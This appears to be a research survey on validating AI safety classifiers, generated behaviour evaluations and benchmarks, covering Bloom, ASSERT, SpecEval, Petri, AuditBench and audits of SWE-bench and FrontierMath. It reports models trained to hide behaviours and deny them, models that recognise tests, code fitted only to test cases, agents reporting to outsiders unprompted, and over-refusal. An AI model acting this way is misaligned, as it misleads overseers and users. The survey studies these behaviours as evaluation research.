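When a model reads a policy and writes out its reasoning, nothing ensures that its verdict follows from that reasoning, even if the reasoning looks like a proof. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain statements that do not reflect the supplied policy. *ConsisGuard* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test such models on the final verdict, and argues for also testing whether the reasoning applies the policy and whether the verdict follows from the reasoning.

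Engineers can recover part of the guarantee by using the classifier only to recognise promises and having a compiled monitor check the order of events. The shop could then add an exception for small refunds to the formula, and the monitor would apply it exactly. This seems better than asking a model to interpret the whole policy, given how much trouble exceptions caused in *SafePyramid*.

### Errors shared with the generator

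Suppose a language model doesn't classify "leave it with me, you'll get your money back" as a promise. If the shop uses this model to write training examples, the model may label such sentences as harmless. An agent built on the same model may then use them freely, and the classifier will let them through. The monitor would therefore be weakest on the violations the agent is most likely to commit.

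Classifiers can inherit errors from the model that labels their training data. *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026), a study outside AI safety, trained a small document classifier on labels from a larger model. On 50 test documents, the classifier made 12 errors in the main category and the larger model made nine. Both were wrong on seven of the same documents, compared with about two expected if the errors were unrelated. Some documents may have been difficult for any model, so the labels need not explain the whole overlap.

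Using a different type of monitor helps somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and a separate classifier together also missed fewer violations than either did alone. But all these monitors learned from the same body of generated examples, so they could still share its gaps. The researchers did not compare the monitors with the model that wrote the examples.

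A shared gap may do less harm when it concerns dangerous knowledge. If the generator leaves out a method it doesn't know, a guarded model with the same knowledge can't explain that method either. This protection disappears when a more knowledgeable model replaces the guarded one but the classifier stays the same.

Checking the examples against the original rule won't find every gap. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a single constitution to generate, balance, audit and evaluate its training data, so the audit can find an example that contradicts the constitution, but not a type of violation missing from it. The shop could look for missing types by having people label a random sample of its agent's real messages, including ones the classifier passed. For very rare violations, the sample would have to be enormous.

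## Validation studies of generated behaviour evaluations

Suppose a team suspects that a model flatters users who hold false beliefs. To measure this behaviour, or to compare two models, the team needs a suite of conversations in which flattery could occur. A language model can write the suite from a one-sentence description of the behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the resulting scores measure flattery, because nobody knows the true rate to compare them with.

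### Model-written questions

One of the datasets in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as power-seeking. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest, with spot checks by crowd workers. One question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help. The answer "Of course, let's start doing that today" counts as power-seeking.

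*Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 project, compared human-written and model-written questions. The largest gap was in power-seeking, where Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. If both sets measured the same inclination equally well, the rates should have been close.

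The human questions weren't clearly better. A judge model gave them a lower average quality score (7.2 out of 10, against 8.1), and the researchers found faults in the dataset, such as missing answer choices. When a newer model rewrote the questions, the gap shrank to two or three points, but only after the researchers told it which topics the human questions covered, so the choice of topic seems to explain part of the original gap.

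The project also introduced a "limit test", which tells a model to give the most power-seeking answer it can and then the least. If the answer stays the same, the question may be confusing or mislabelled, and can't reveal much about the model's inclinations.

Even a good multiple-choice question measures only how a model describes its own behaviour. A model could answer that flattery is wrong and then flatter a customer, so newer tools generate whole conversations to test what the model does.

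### How Bloom builds a suite

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool that starts from a "seed". This is a file containing a description of the behaviour, any example conversations, and settings such as the number of turns. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples, and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might appear.
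2. **Ideation.** A model writes scenarios. Each specifies a situation, a simulated user, the tested model's instructions and any tools it has.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and invents the results of tool calls, adapting to the tested model's replies. It stops when it has elicited the behaviour or reached the turn limit.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. It can also score other qualities, such as realism. Another model then writes a report on the whole suite.

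The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

One of Bloom's published suites measures "delusional sycophancy", which is close to the shop's concern but narrower. Its description covers "fantastical or psychotic beliefs", such as a user's belief in telepathic communication with a pet. The shop's sentence would also cover a customer who wrongly thinks a kettle has a five-year guarantee, and it leaves open whether the model may praise a customer's curiosity while correcting the mistake. If the shop gave Bloom only that sentence, a model would make these decisions in Bloom's first two stages. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to read sample conversations and adjust the settings before a large run.

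Anthropic reported elicitation rates for delusional sycophancy of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't predict how often ordinary users would see the behaviour, because the simulated user tries to elicit it.

### Telling a prompted quirk from normal behaviour

Since the true rates are unknown, Gupta and colleagues created models with a known difference. For each of ten quirks, they instructed a Claude model to show the quirk and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They hid the instruction from the judge and from the model playing the user. Each suite had 50 conversations, and they ran each comparison three times. Anthropic gives these approximate elicitation rates for four of the quirks:

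| Quirk | Ordinary model | Model told to show the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Defending objects as if they had moral worth | 0% | 68–72% |
| Deferring to users | 0% | 43–45% |
| Writing code that only fits the test cases | 39% | 86–87% |
| Self-promotion (with example conversations) | 65% | 57% |

Bloom separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks, all except self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model promotes itself about as much as the instructed one. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the result.

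A more basic limitation of the test is that the instruction to each quirky model used the exact description in Bloom's seed, so the tested model, the scenario writer and the judge all worked from the same words. If the description of flattery mentioned praise but not quiet agreement, the quirky model would praise people, the scenarios would invite praise, and the judge would find it. Bloom would pass the test but still miss quiet agreement, even if that was the behaviour its users were worried about.

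A judge that gave high scores to any strange behaviour might also separate the two versions. Researchers could rule this out by running the flattery suite on models with unrelated quirks and checking that those models score low.

### Comparing judges with people

Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scorers rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. With only 40 transcripts, the true value for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the Claude models also had an advantage, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying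 those models' mistakes.

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. Suppose people give four transcripts scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 5, 7, 8 and 10. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1. One of the human scores reaches the threshold of 7 and three of the judge's do, so the elicitation rate is 25% by the human scores and 75% by the judge's. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups.

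The people in this comparison were Bloom's developers. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) extended Bloom and asked a wider group to judge difficult cases. They recruited 60 people, five from each of 12 countries. Each person labelled 31 short texts according to whether the AI showed the behaviour, partly showed it or didn't show it. In one text, a user attributes symptoms to *usog*, a folk belief about illness. The AI rejects this explanation and names medical causes, but helps the user keep a log for a doctor. The majority in every country gave lenient labels for delusional sycophancy. On stereotyping, majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than those elsewhere. Only one of the study's 11 questions produced the same majority label in all 12 countries.

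The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a weighted kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.633 with the majority labels. Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same and matched the majority label 67.7% of the time. These results don't contradict Bloom's 0.86, because kappa is a different measure and Ayad and colleagues chose questions on which people might differ. With only five people per country, some of the national differences may also be due to chance. But the study shows that a judge can agree well with one team and less well with the public, whose members disagree among themselves. People may also change their criteria as they grade.

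### One description, several possible suites

Bloom's results depend on which models run it. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios and the judge fixed but changed the model that played the user. One tested model had the quirk of becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation. Its average score was only about one point above the ordinary model's when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points above it when other models did.

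Results can also depend on which model writes the scenarios. When Gupta and colleagues asked four models for scenarios to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost entirely neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the others did. A tested model could look balanced on one set and biased on another, so the team asks researchers to publish the seed with every result.

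Rankings are somewhat more stable than rates. The team compared four Claude models on self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour their own work when they are supposed to judge neutrally. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical). It was 0.66 when the number of example conversations varied, 0.63 when conversation length varied, and 0.38 when the reasoning effort of Bloom's own models varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version, but the order of the other three changed.

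Ayad and colleagues found even larger shifts when they added a country to the scenarios. On political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 out of 10 with no country specified and averaged 2.72 across the 12 countries. This may be a real difference in behaviour, since the scenarios for some countries covered religion or colonial history instead of American party politics, and "political bias" may be too broad a name for one score.

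### ASSERT

Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes an open-source tool for testing whether agents follow product rules, such as when a support agent may issue a refund. The tool does more work on the specification before generating any tests.

First, a model turns the written requirement into a detailed definition with edge cases, and then into a taxonomy of permitted and forbidden behaviours. For the shop, sympathy with a frustrated customer might be permitted, while confirming a guarantee that doesn't exist might be forbidden. Developers can edit the taxonomy before the next stage.

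Next, the developer names the conditions that matter, and ASSERT generates test cases across them. Four types of customer, three types of false belief and two sets of tools give 24 combinations, so ten cases for each would make a suite of 240. This stratification prevents the generator from filling the suite with easy cases, such as polite customers who accept the first correction.

ASSERT then runs the cases and records the replies, tool calls and intermediate steps. A judge scores each trace against the relevant entry in the taxonomy and cites the message or action that led to its verdict. In Microsoft's example, a travel-planning agent refused too much in two of five scenarios and broke its policy in three. A single combined score would hide that these faults need opposite corrections.

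Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house baseline on five behaviours, including sycophancy, in three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended range of behaviour, found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting, and separated stronger systems from weaker ones more than four times as well. Microsoft gives only ratios, so the 1.2 could mean a rise from 50% to 60% or from 80% to 96%. It also doesn't explain how it defined the intended range, and if the definition came from ASSERT's own taxonomy, the comparison would favour ASSERT.

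Across more than ten behaviours, the judges typically agreed with people on 80% to 90% of cases, and people agreed with each other on about 90%. That looks close to the best a judge could do. But simple agreement can mislead when violations are rare. If 50 of 1,000 cases are violations, a judge that passes every case agrees with a perfect human grader 95% of the time.

Good agreement on scores doesn't show that the test cases are good, so they need a separate check. Experts who reviewed 15 generated datasets for Microsoft found them generally well aligned with the intended policies. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people rated 160 scenarios from another generator for realism, correct labelling and suitable tools, and gave the same pass or fail verdict on 147 (91.9%). The most common problems included unclear roles and scenarios that didn't match the risk they were meant to test.

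The developers of Bloom and ASSERT each validated their own tool. They chose which comparisons to make, which behaviours to test and which results to publish, so their studies are weaker evidence than independent tests with the same results would be.

### Testing models against published documents

An evaluation suite can also start from a company's statement of how its models should behave. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 generated scenarios for each statement and turned them into prompts over several rounds. The final suite had 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all. Sixteen models answered them, and judge models decided whether each answer complied with its statement.

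The main measure is "three-way consistency", in which a company's model answers the prompts and a model from the same company judges the answers against the company's own document. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. Because the judge is the company's own model, the company can hardly object that an outsider's judge misread its document. But a model that misunderstands a statement in the document might violate it when answering and then miss the violation when judging. This seems to have had little effect, because the scores were similar when averaged over judges from all three companies.

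The differences between the companies are harder to interpret because each company's models were judged against a different document. Google's was a set of rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022. The prompts may also have been unusually hard for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 wrote, answered and scored the candidate prompts, and the researchers then chose prompts with a wide range of scores so that the suite would include failures. OpenAI's 75.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often its models follow their rules in ordinary conversations.

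Some failures came from the wording of a statement. OpenAI's document told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if it was wrong. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges read the statement too narrowly and missed its intent. The judges may instead have read it correctly, and the statement may be badly written, like the conflicting rules in the later version that Xie and colleagues examined. In either case, the low score gives the false impression that the models ignore emergencies. Ahmed and colleagues noticed this only because they read the judges' explanations.

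Other statements were easier to test, such as one requiring refusals to be about a sentence long and never preachy. Claude models complied with OpenAI's document better overall, but they did poorly on this statement because many of their refusals were long.

### Searching for behaviours that nobody has named

Bloom, ASSERT and SpecEval all need a description of the behaviour in advance. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents a tool for finding behaviours that researchers haven't thought to measure. A researcher writes a short instruction, and an "auditor" model turns it into a conversation with the tested model. In one instruction, the auditor plays a patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write the beginning of the tested model's reply. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such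 as deceiving the user, so it may flag behaviour that wasn't in the instruction.

Anthropic released Petri with 111 instructions and tried them on 14 models. Several models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Some did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly responding to the conventions of a story. The pattern in Petri's transcripts is real, but it isn't clear what these models would do in an actual company.

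People still have to think of the instructions, so the search is only partly open. Anthropic reports that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at varying one that a person has written. It also warns that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the instructions are not designed to elicit any given behaviour. A low average for flattery might only mean that few of the conversations were likely to prompt it.

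When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation was only between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 also gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misbehaviour than other judges did, so Anthropic averaged the results over five judges and five auditors.

A researcher can use Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure how common it is. Anthropic has connected the two tools. It has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see Petri's results as neutral.

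### Trained and hidden traits

The ten quirks in Bloom's validation were probably easier to detect than a trait that a model acquires in training. The instruction to show a quirk is in the model's context for every reply, so the quirk is likely to appear in most scenarios. A trained trait may depend on a rare trigger. If only one scenario in 100 triggers it, a suite of 50 conversations has about a 60% chance of missing it. Training can also teach a model to deny having the trait.

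*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then not to confess to it. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery and deferring to users, resemble Bloom's quirks. An investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. When the agent had access to summaries of Petri conversations, the success rate was slightly lower, at 30.9%. The best tool sampled the model's continuations of many different pieces of text and raised the rate to 58.0%.

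Petri's summaries helped the agent identify some behaviours. It identified deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. This may be because deference often appears only after a user has pushed back a few times. But the agent identified a concern for animal welfare less often with the summaries, 37 times compared with 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the drop to Petri's default instructions, which mostly create opportunities for serious sabotage.

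These success rates don't apply to Bloom, because the agent had to discover the behaviour without a description. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated evaluation the description, each of the 56 models showed its trained behaviour more strongly than the original model did. So a generated suite can detect trained traits if someone describes them first and the training made them strong enough.

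Success also depends on how the model acquired the trait. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents about their behaviour, but was much less helpful with models trained on example conversations. A trait that arises by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find than either kind.

### When a model recognises the test

A tested model may behave differently if it realises that the user is simulated. Suppose a model flatters 30% of the deluded users it believes are real and 5% of those it recognises as simulated. If it recognises 60% of a suite's conversations as tests, the measured rate will be 15%, half the rate for real users.

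Generated conversations contain many clues that they are artificial. Anthropic found that Petri's simulated users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. In one scenario, the messages were dated before the end of some tested models' training data, which would be impossible in a live conversation.

In Bloom's published results, Claude Opus 4.5 was one of four models that repeatedly showed signs of recognising the tests. Its 0% rate for delusional sycophancy could therefore mean that it doesn't encourage delusions, or that it noticed the test. For this suite, Gupta and colleagues had also turned off the tested models' written reasoning, where models often mention suspecting a test. Researchers can discard conversations in which a model mentions this, but not those in which it recognises the test without saying so.

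Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make the tests more realistic. A second model reads each of the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if one seems implausible, and the researchers also rewrote the instructions by hand. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they recognised a test by a median of 47.3%. But the revised scenarios buried the opportunity to misbehave in ordinary material, and some models failed to notice it. A model may therefore score well because it missed the opportunity.

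Another measure of realism doesn't depend on what the tested model writes about its suspicions. As *Measuring eval awareness* explains, a judge model compares a test transcript with real ones, and the "realism win rate" is how often it picks the test as more realistic. If tests were indistinguishable from real use, the rate would be about 50%. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) has the tested model criticise the auditor's draft messages and choose the most realistic one. This raised the win rate, but it stayed well below 50%:

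| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With criticism of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Researchers therefore can't correct for unrealistic tests by adding a fixed amount to every model's score.

Making individual messages more realistic may not make an audit more realistic as a whole. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* gave the auditor a generator of more lifelike user messages for tests of sycophancy. Individual messages became more realistic, but whole transcripts remained as easy to tell from real ones. The researchers attribute this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural shape of the conversations. A suite that tests responses to delusional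 users can't remove the harmful scenarios, because it has to include such users.

Anthropic found that Claude models often mistake real conversations about harmful situations for tests. This makes the win rate harder to interpret, because a judge may pick out the test by choosing the more harmful transcript. It could also make some test scores more accurate than they seem, since a model that treats a real deluded user as part of a test may behave with that user as it did in the suite.

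An add-on for the third version of Petri tests a model with its real instructions and inside the software it normally runs in. The shop could do something similar, since it already has its agent's instructions and tools, but a language model would still write the customer's messages.

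## Audits of benchmarks built from a written request

Bloom and ASSERT test how a model behaves, so a judge can score whatever the model does. A capability test also needs correct answers. To test whether the shop's agent can work out the refund when a customer returns half of a discounted order, someone has to know the right amount.

Two recent systems generate whole benchmarks, including the answers, from a plain-language request. Their developers report that more than 90% of the items are valid. Auditors have found much higher error rates in well-known benchmarks built largely by people, but those auditors were looking for different faults.

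### From a request to a task that runs

Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, use agents to build benchmarks for software-engineering tools out of real code on GitHub. One of their requests asks for bugs in popular Java projects, each with a test that exposes the bug. The system has four phases:

1. Claude Opus 5 turns the request into search rules. "Popular", for example, becomes at least 100 stars on GitHub. It also writes a construction plan, which lists the files to produce and the checks that each task must pass. A judge model reviews both and can send them back.
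2. Search agents look for candidates that fit the rules, such as a recorded code change that fixes a bug and adds a test.
3. Construction agents turn candidates into tasks. For a bug, the agent separates the fix from the test, then rebuilds the old program with the test but without the fix. After each stage, software runs the agent's scripts in a fresh container, an isolated environment that holds nothing from the agent's earlier work. The test has to fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one, and the scripts have to reject an empty answer.
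4. Software puts all the tasks behind one set of commands and tries these in another fresh container.

For 108 of the 198 finished tasks, at least one stage failed at first in a fresh container, most often because a build relied on something left over in the agent's own container.

Bouzenia and Pradel requested 50 tasks of each of four kinds: repairing bugs, reproducing reported issues, tuning a compiler and fixing warnings from a code-analysis tool. They got 198, of which 196 remained after packaging. Search and construction took an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 in model fees per task. These figures exclude the work of writing the requests, which averaged 1,291 words and went through up to six revisions.

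### What counted as a valid task

The researchers wrote scripts to check every task against seven criteria, such as whether its source exists, whether it fits the request's filters, whether it builds and whether its commands give the expected results. Of the 198 tasks, 180 (91%) met all seven. Nine of the other 18 did not fit the filters. Some of these came from projects with too few merged code contributions, and such tasks may still be usable.

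The coding agent Codex produced 200 tasks from the same requests at $0.07 each, but only 10 met all the criteria. Each valid task therefore cost $1.40, compared with about $0.87 for BenchMeUp. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Codex, which ran entirely on the cheap model that BenchMeUp uses for construction, while BenchMeUp searched with Claude Opus 5.

Bouzenia and Pradel also inspected 40 tasks by hand and judged 37 of them valid. But in six of the 40, the command that decides whether a submission is correct missed special cases. One such command accepted a patch that marked the failing test as "skipped". With a sample of 40, the true share of tasks with this kind of defect could plausibly be from 7% to 29%.

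None of the seven criteria covers whether a check accepts a correct solution that differs from the developers' own. In the hand inspection, the researchers submitted only recorded solutions and deliberately wrong ones, so they could not have found the over-strict checks that were common in SpecGuardBench. Bug-repair tools can at least see the test and adapt to it. The 91% therefore shows only that tasks run and match the request. Bouzenia and Pradel recommend inspecting a sample before using a generated benchmark.

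### Rebuilding questions around a model's mistakes

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchHarness, a system that generates questions about images and audio. GPT-6.1-Sol splits a request into one to three subtasks, finds existing datasets with suitable material, and rewrites individual samples into new questions. It then reviews each question, repairs it if necessary and reviews it again. The researchers built 16 benchmarks of 200 questions each, seven using images, five using audio and four using both.

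One question shows a map with four labelled states. The model must identify the northernmost state and where water from one of its reservoirs first emerges from a tunnel. The correct answer is Esopus Creek, but the tested model chose Ashokan Reservoir, which the water reaches later.

Benchmark Agent, an earlier version of the system, produced questions that people accepted 96% to 99% of the time on five benchmarks. But a judge model gave these benchmarks only 30 to 51 points out of 100 for how deeply they tested the intended skill. Prompting a model directly for a whole benchmark worked worse. On one art benchmark, the results scored at least 94 for format but only 17 to 43 for matching the request, where Benchmark Agent scored 74.

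BenchHarness adds a step that makes questions harder. A Qwen3.8 model answers the current set, and GPT-6.1-Sol rechecks the reference answer wherever the Qwen model's answer differs. It compares the confirmed mistakes with similar questions that the Qwen model got right, then writes advice on what made the difference. The system uses this advice to build new questions from the original material. Fourteen of the 16 benchmarks went through one or two such rounds.

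Human reviewers checked the answers to all 3,200 questions and found 98.2% correct, which leaves about 58 incorrect answers. Two reviewers also independently judged whether 50 questions per benchmark used the supplied material and tested the requested skill.

The 98.2% figure may be too high, because the people checking the answers had help from GPT-6.1-Sol, the model that wrote the questions. If the model was wrong about a tunnel in New York, for example, it would probably repeat the error during the review, and few reviewers would know enough to correct it. Its instructions also say to treat the annotations in the source datasets as correct, so an error there could pass through every stage.

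Xiong and colleagues report that Benchmark Agent took 0.2 to 0.3 minutes per question, compared with five or six minutes for a person. BenchHarness has more stages and is presumably slower.

### Error rates in benchmarks built largely by people

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in open-source Python code. Developers wrote the code and tests for their own projects, and researchers later collected them. Before the benchmark's release in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and only tasks that passed were included.

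OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362. The audit would be especially likely to miss tests that accept incomplete fixes, because models pass them.

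Most of the flaws were tests that required more than the problem description specified. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix with a differently named function fails. In another, the tests cover three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to screen all 731 public tasks, and the filter flagged 286. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Reviews by five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall, though the 445 unflagged tasks were not examined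 as closely.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers' count is right, only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those have tests that check too little, which makes them easy to pass.

Questions written by specialists can have many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, a note on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected June release, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The 42% figure is for the whole set, but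 it may include errors too small to affect the answer.

| Benchmark | Items examined | Who checked them | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMeUp's four | All 198 | Scripts by the system's developers | 9% |
| BenchHarness's sixteen | All 3,200 | People, helped by the model that wrote the questions | 1.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% of the 138 (16.4% of all 500) |
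| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 by a filter, then the 286 it flagged | Agents with a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | AI-assisted review, then people | 42% |

This table is not enough to show that agents build better benchmarks than people do. OpenAI's auditors could study many failed attempts by strong models, and they looked specifically for tests that reject correct work. Nobody has examined the generated benchmarks that way. BenchMeUp's bug tasks also reuse tests that developers wrote to check one specific change, as SWE-bench does. A better comparison for the 91% would be SWE-bench Verified on the day of its release, when engineers had just approved every task.

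### Why hard tasks are so often broken

Benchmark builders want tasks that current models fail, since a task that every model passes can't separate them. But a model can fail because the task is hard or because the task is broken. Suppose a fraction *b* of all tasks is broken in a way that makes every model fail, and a model fails a fraction *f* of the sound ones. The broken share of its failures is then

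*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 5% of tasks are broken and the model fails half of the sound ones, about 10% of its failures are broken tasks. If a stronger model fails only 5% of the sound tasks, the broken share of its failures rises to 51%. A benchmark built only from the tasks that the stronger model failed would therefore be about half broken. This effect can produce figures like the 59.4% in OpenAI's first audit.

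BenchHarness reduces the problem by rechecking the reference answer before treating a disagreement as a mistake, and by building new questions instead of keeping the failed ones. Using Qwen models to supply the mistakes probably helps too if they are weaker than GPT-6.1-Sol, because a weaker model fails more of the sound questions. The weak point is again that GPT-6.1-Sol checks its own answers. If it confirms a wrong one, it will count a correct reply as a mistake and may write advice that leads to more questions with the same fault.

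Questions aimed at one model's mistakes may also make that model look worse than its rivals. *EvalBuilder* (2026) instead has an agent build a small benchmark meant to rank models the same way as an expensive one. The researchers then test it on models whose results the agent never saw. Since the agent isn't looking for failures, it has no particular reason to collect broken tasks, but the small benchmark could still reproduce the effects of any broken tasks in the expensive one.

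Broken tasks also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that its description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's history.

### Answers that the generator could not find

A model that can't solve a problem can't reliably check a proposed answer by reasoning alone. Having several copies of the model vote doesn't help much if they all make the same mistake. This limits how hard a generated benchmark can be, unless the answers come from a source other than the model's own reasoning.

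The simplest way around this is to start from the answer. A program can multiply two large primes to create a factoring problem that it could not solve itself. In BenchMeUp's bug tasks, the agent starts with a working fix and removes it. BenchHarness can do the same with audio, because its tools turn a written conversation into speech and overlap the speakers. The script then provides the correct record of who said what, which the tested model has to work out from the audio. The question about the tunnel has no such safeguard, so its answer is only as reliable as GPT-6.1-Sol's knowledge and sources.

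When a program can check an answer by running it, nobody needs to know the answer in advance. In BenchMeUp's compiler tasks, a tool looks for settings that make a program run faster without changing its output, and a computer can check both the speed and the output. But being able to check answers doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. The tool that Bouzenia and Pradel tried found settings at least 2% faster than a standard option for 21 of 50 programs, and some of the other 29 may have no such settings.

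A hidden reference solution, such as the developers' own fix, shows that the task is possible, but the tests may still reject other correct solutions, as in the `get_annotation` task.

A mathematics benchmark can include problems that were unsolved when they were chosen, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify proofs that the benchmark's authors could not have written. Epoch AI runs a benchmark based on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and links to the Lean proofs of models' solutions where these are public. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

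To test refund calculations, the shop can compute the correct refund before the customer's message is written. A program can invent an order, apply the discount, choose which items come back and calculate the refund, so a language model only has to write the message. The arithmetic will be right, but if the refund policy doesn't specify how to split a discount across a partly returned order, someone at the shop has to decide that first.

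## Interviews, user studies and reports from deployment

Most of the experiments described so far started from an existing specification. At a company, people have to write the specification themselves and then confirm that the generated checks match it, and both tasks are harder than they look.

### Engineers who don't know what to check

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning. Eight came from five companies, including a car maker and a telecommunications company, and two were academics with industry experience. Their roles ranged from model developer to functional safety manager. Their difficulties with specifying monitors fell into five groups:

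- They lacked conditions to check. Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics and limits for a monitor.
- They couldn't explain the model's decisions or describe how it might fail. Four called it a black box.
- They had no guidelines for selecting data. A monitor can collect unusual inputs for retraining, but only if someone has defined "unusual".
- Monitors used scarce computing power in a car, and requiring a second opinion on each detection lowered the share of real objects that the system detected.
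- Safety standards offered little guidance on machine learning, so companies often relied on the monitor alone for safety.

The first two groups block generation directly. A compiler can turn "raise an alarm if confidence falls below 0.8" into code, but someone has to choose the 0.8. Suppose a detector's answers at that confidence are right 95% of the time on clear days and 60% in fog. Engineers need to measure such differences before they can choose a sensible threshold. One interviewee agreed that confidence was important, but asked "what can actually go wrong here?"

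A failure model describes how a fault in one part of a system spreads until the whole system fails. In ordinary braking software, engineers can trace how a stuck sensor leads to a late stop, and add a check at each step. One interviewee could see only the learned system's inputs and outputs, and couldn't tell whether a mistake came from classification, planning or execution. Without a failure model, a generator has no list of failures from which to write checks or test scenarios. The supplier had also refused to disclose all the details, so Heyn and colleagues recommend less restrictive protection of intellectual property. Disclosure would help engineers separate the stages, but they would still struggle to predict from a network's parameters how it will fail.

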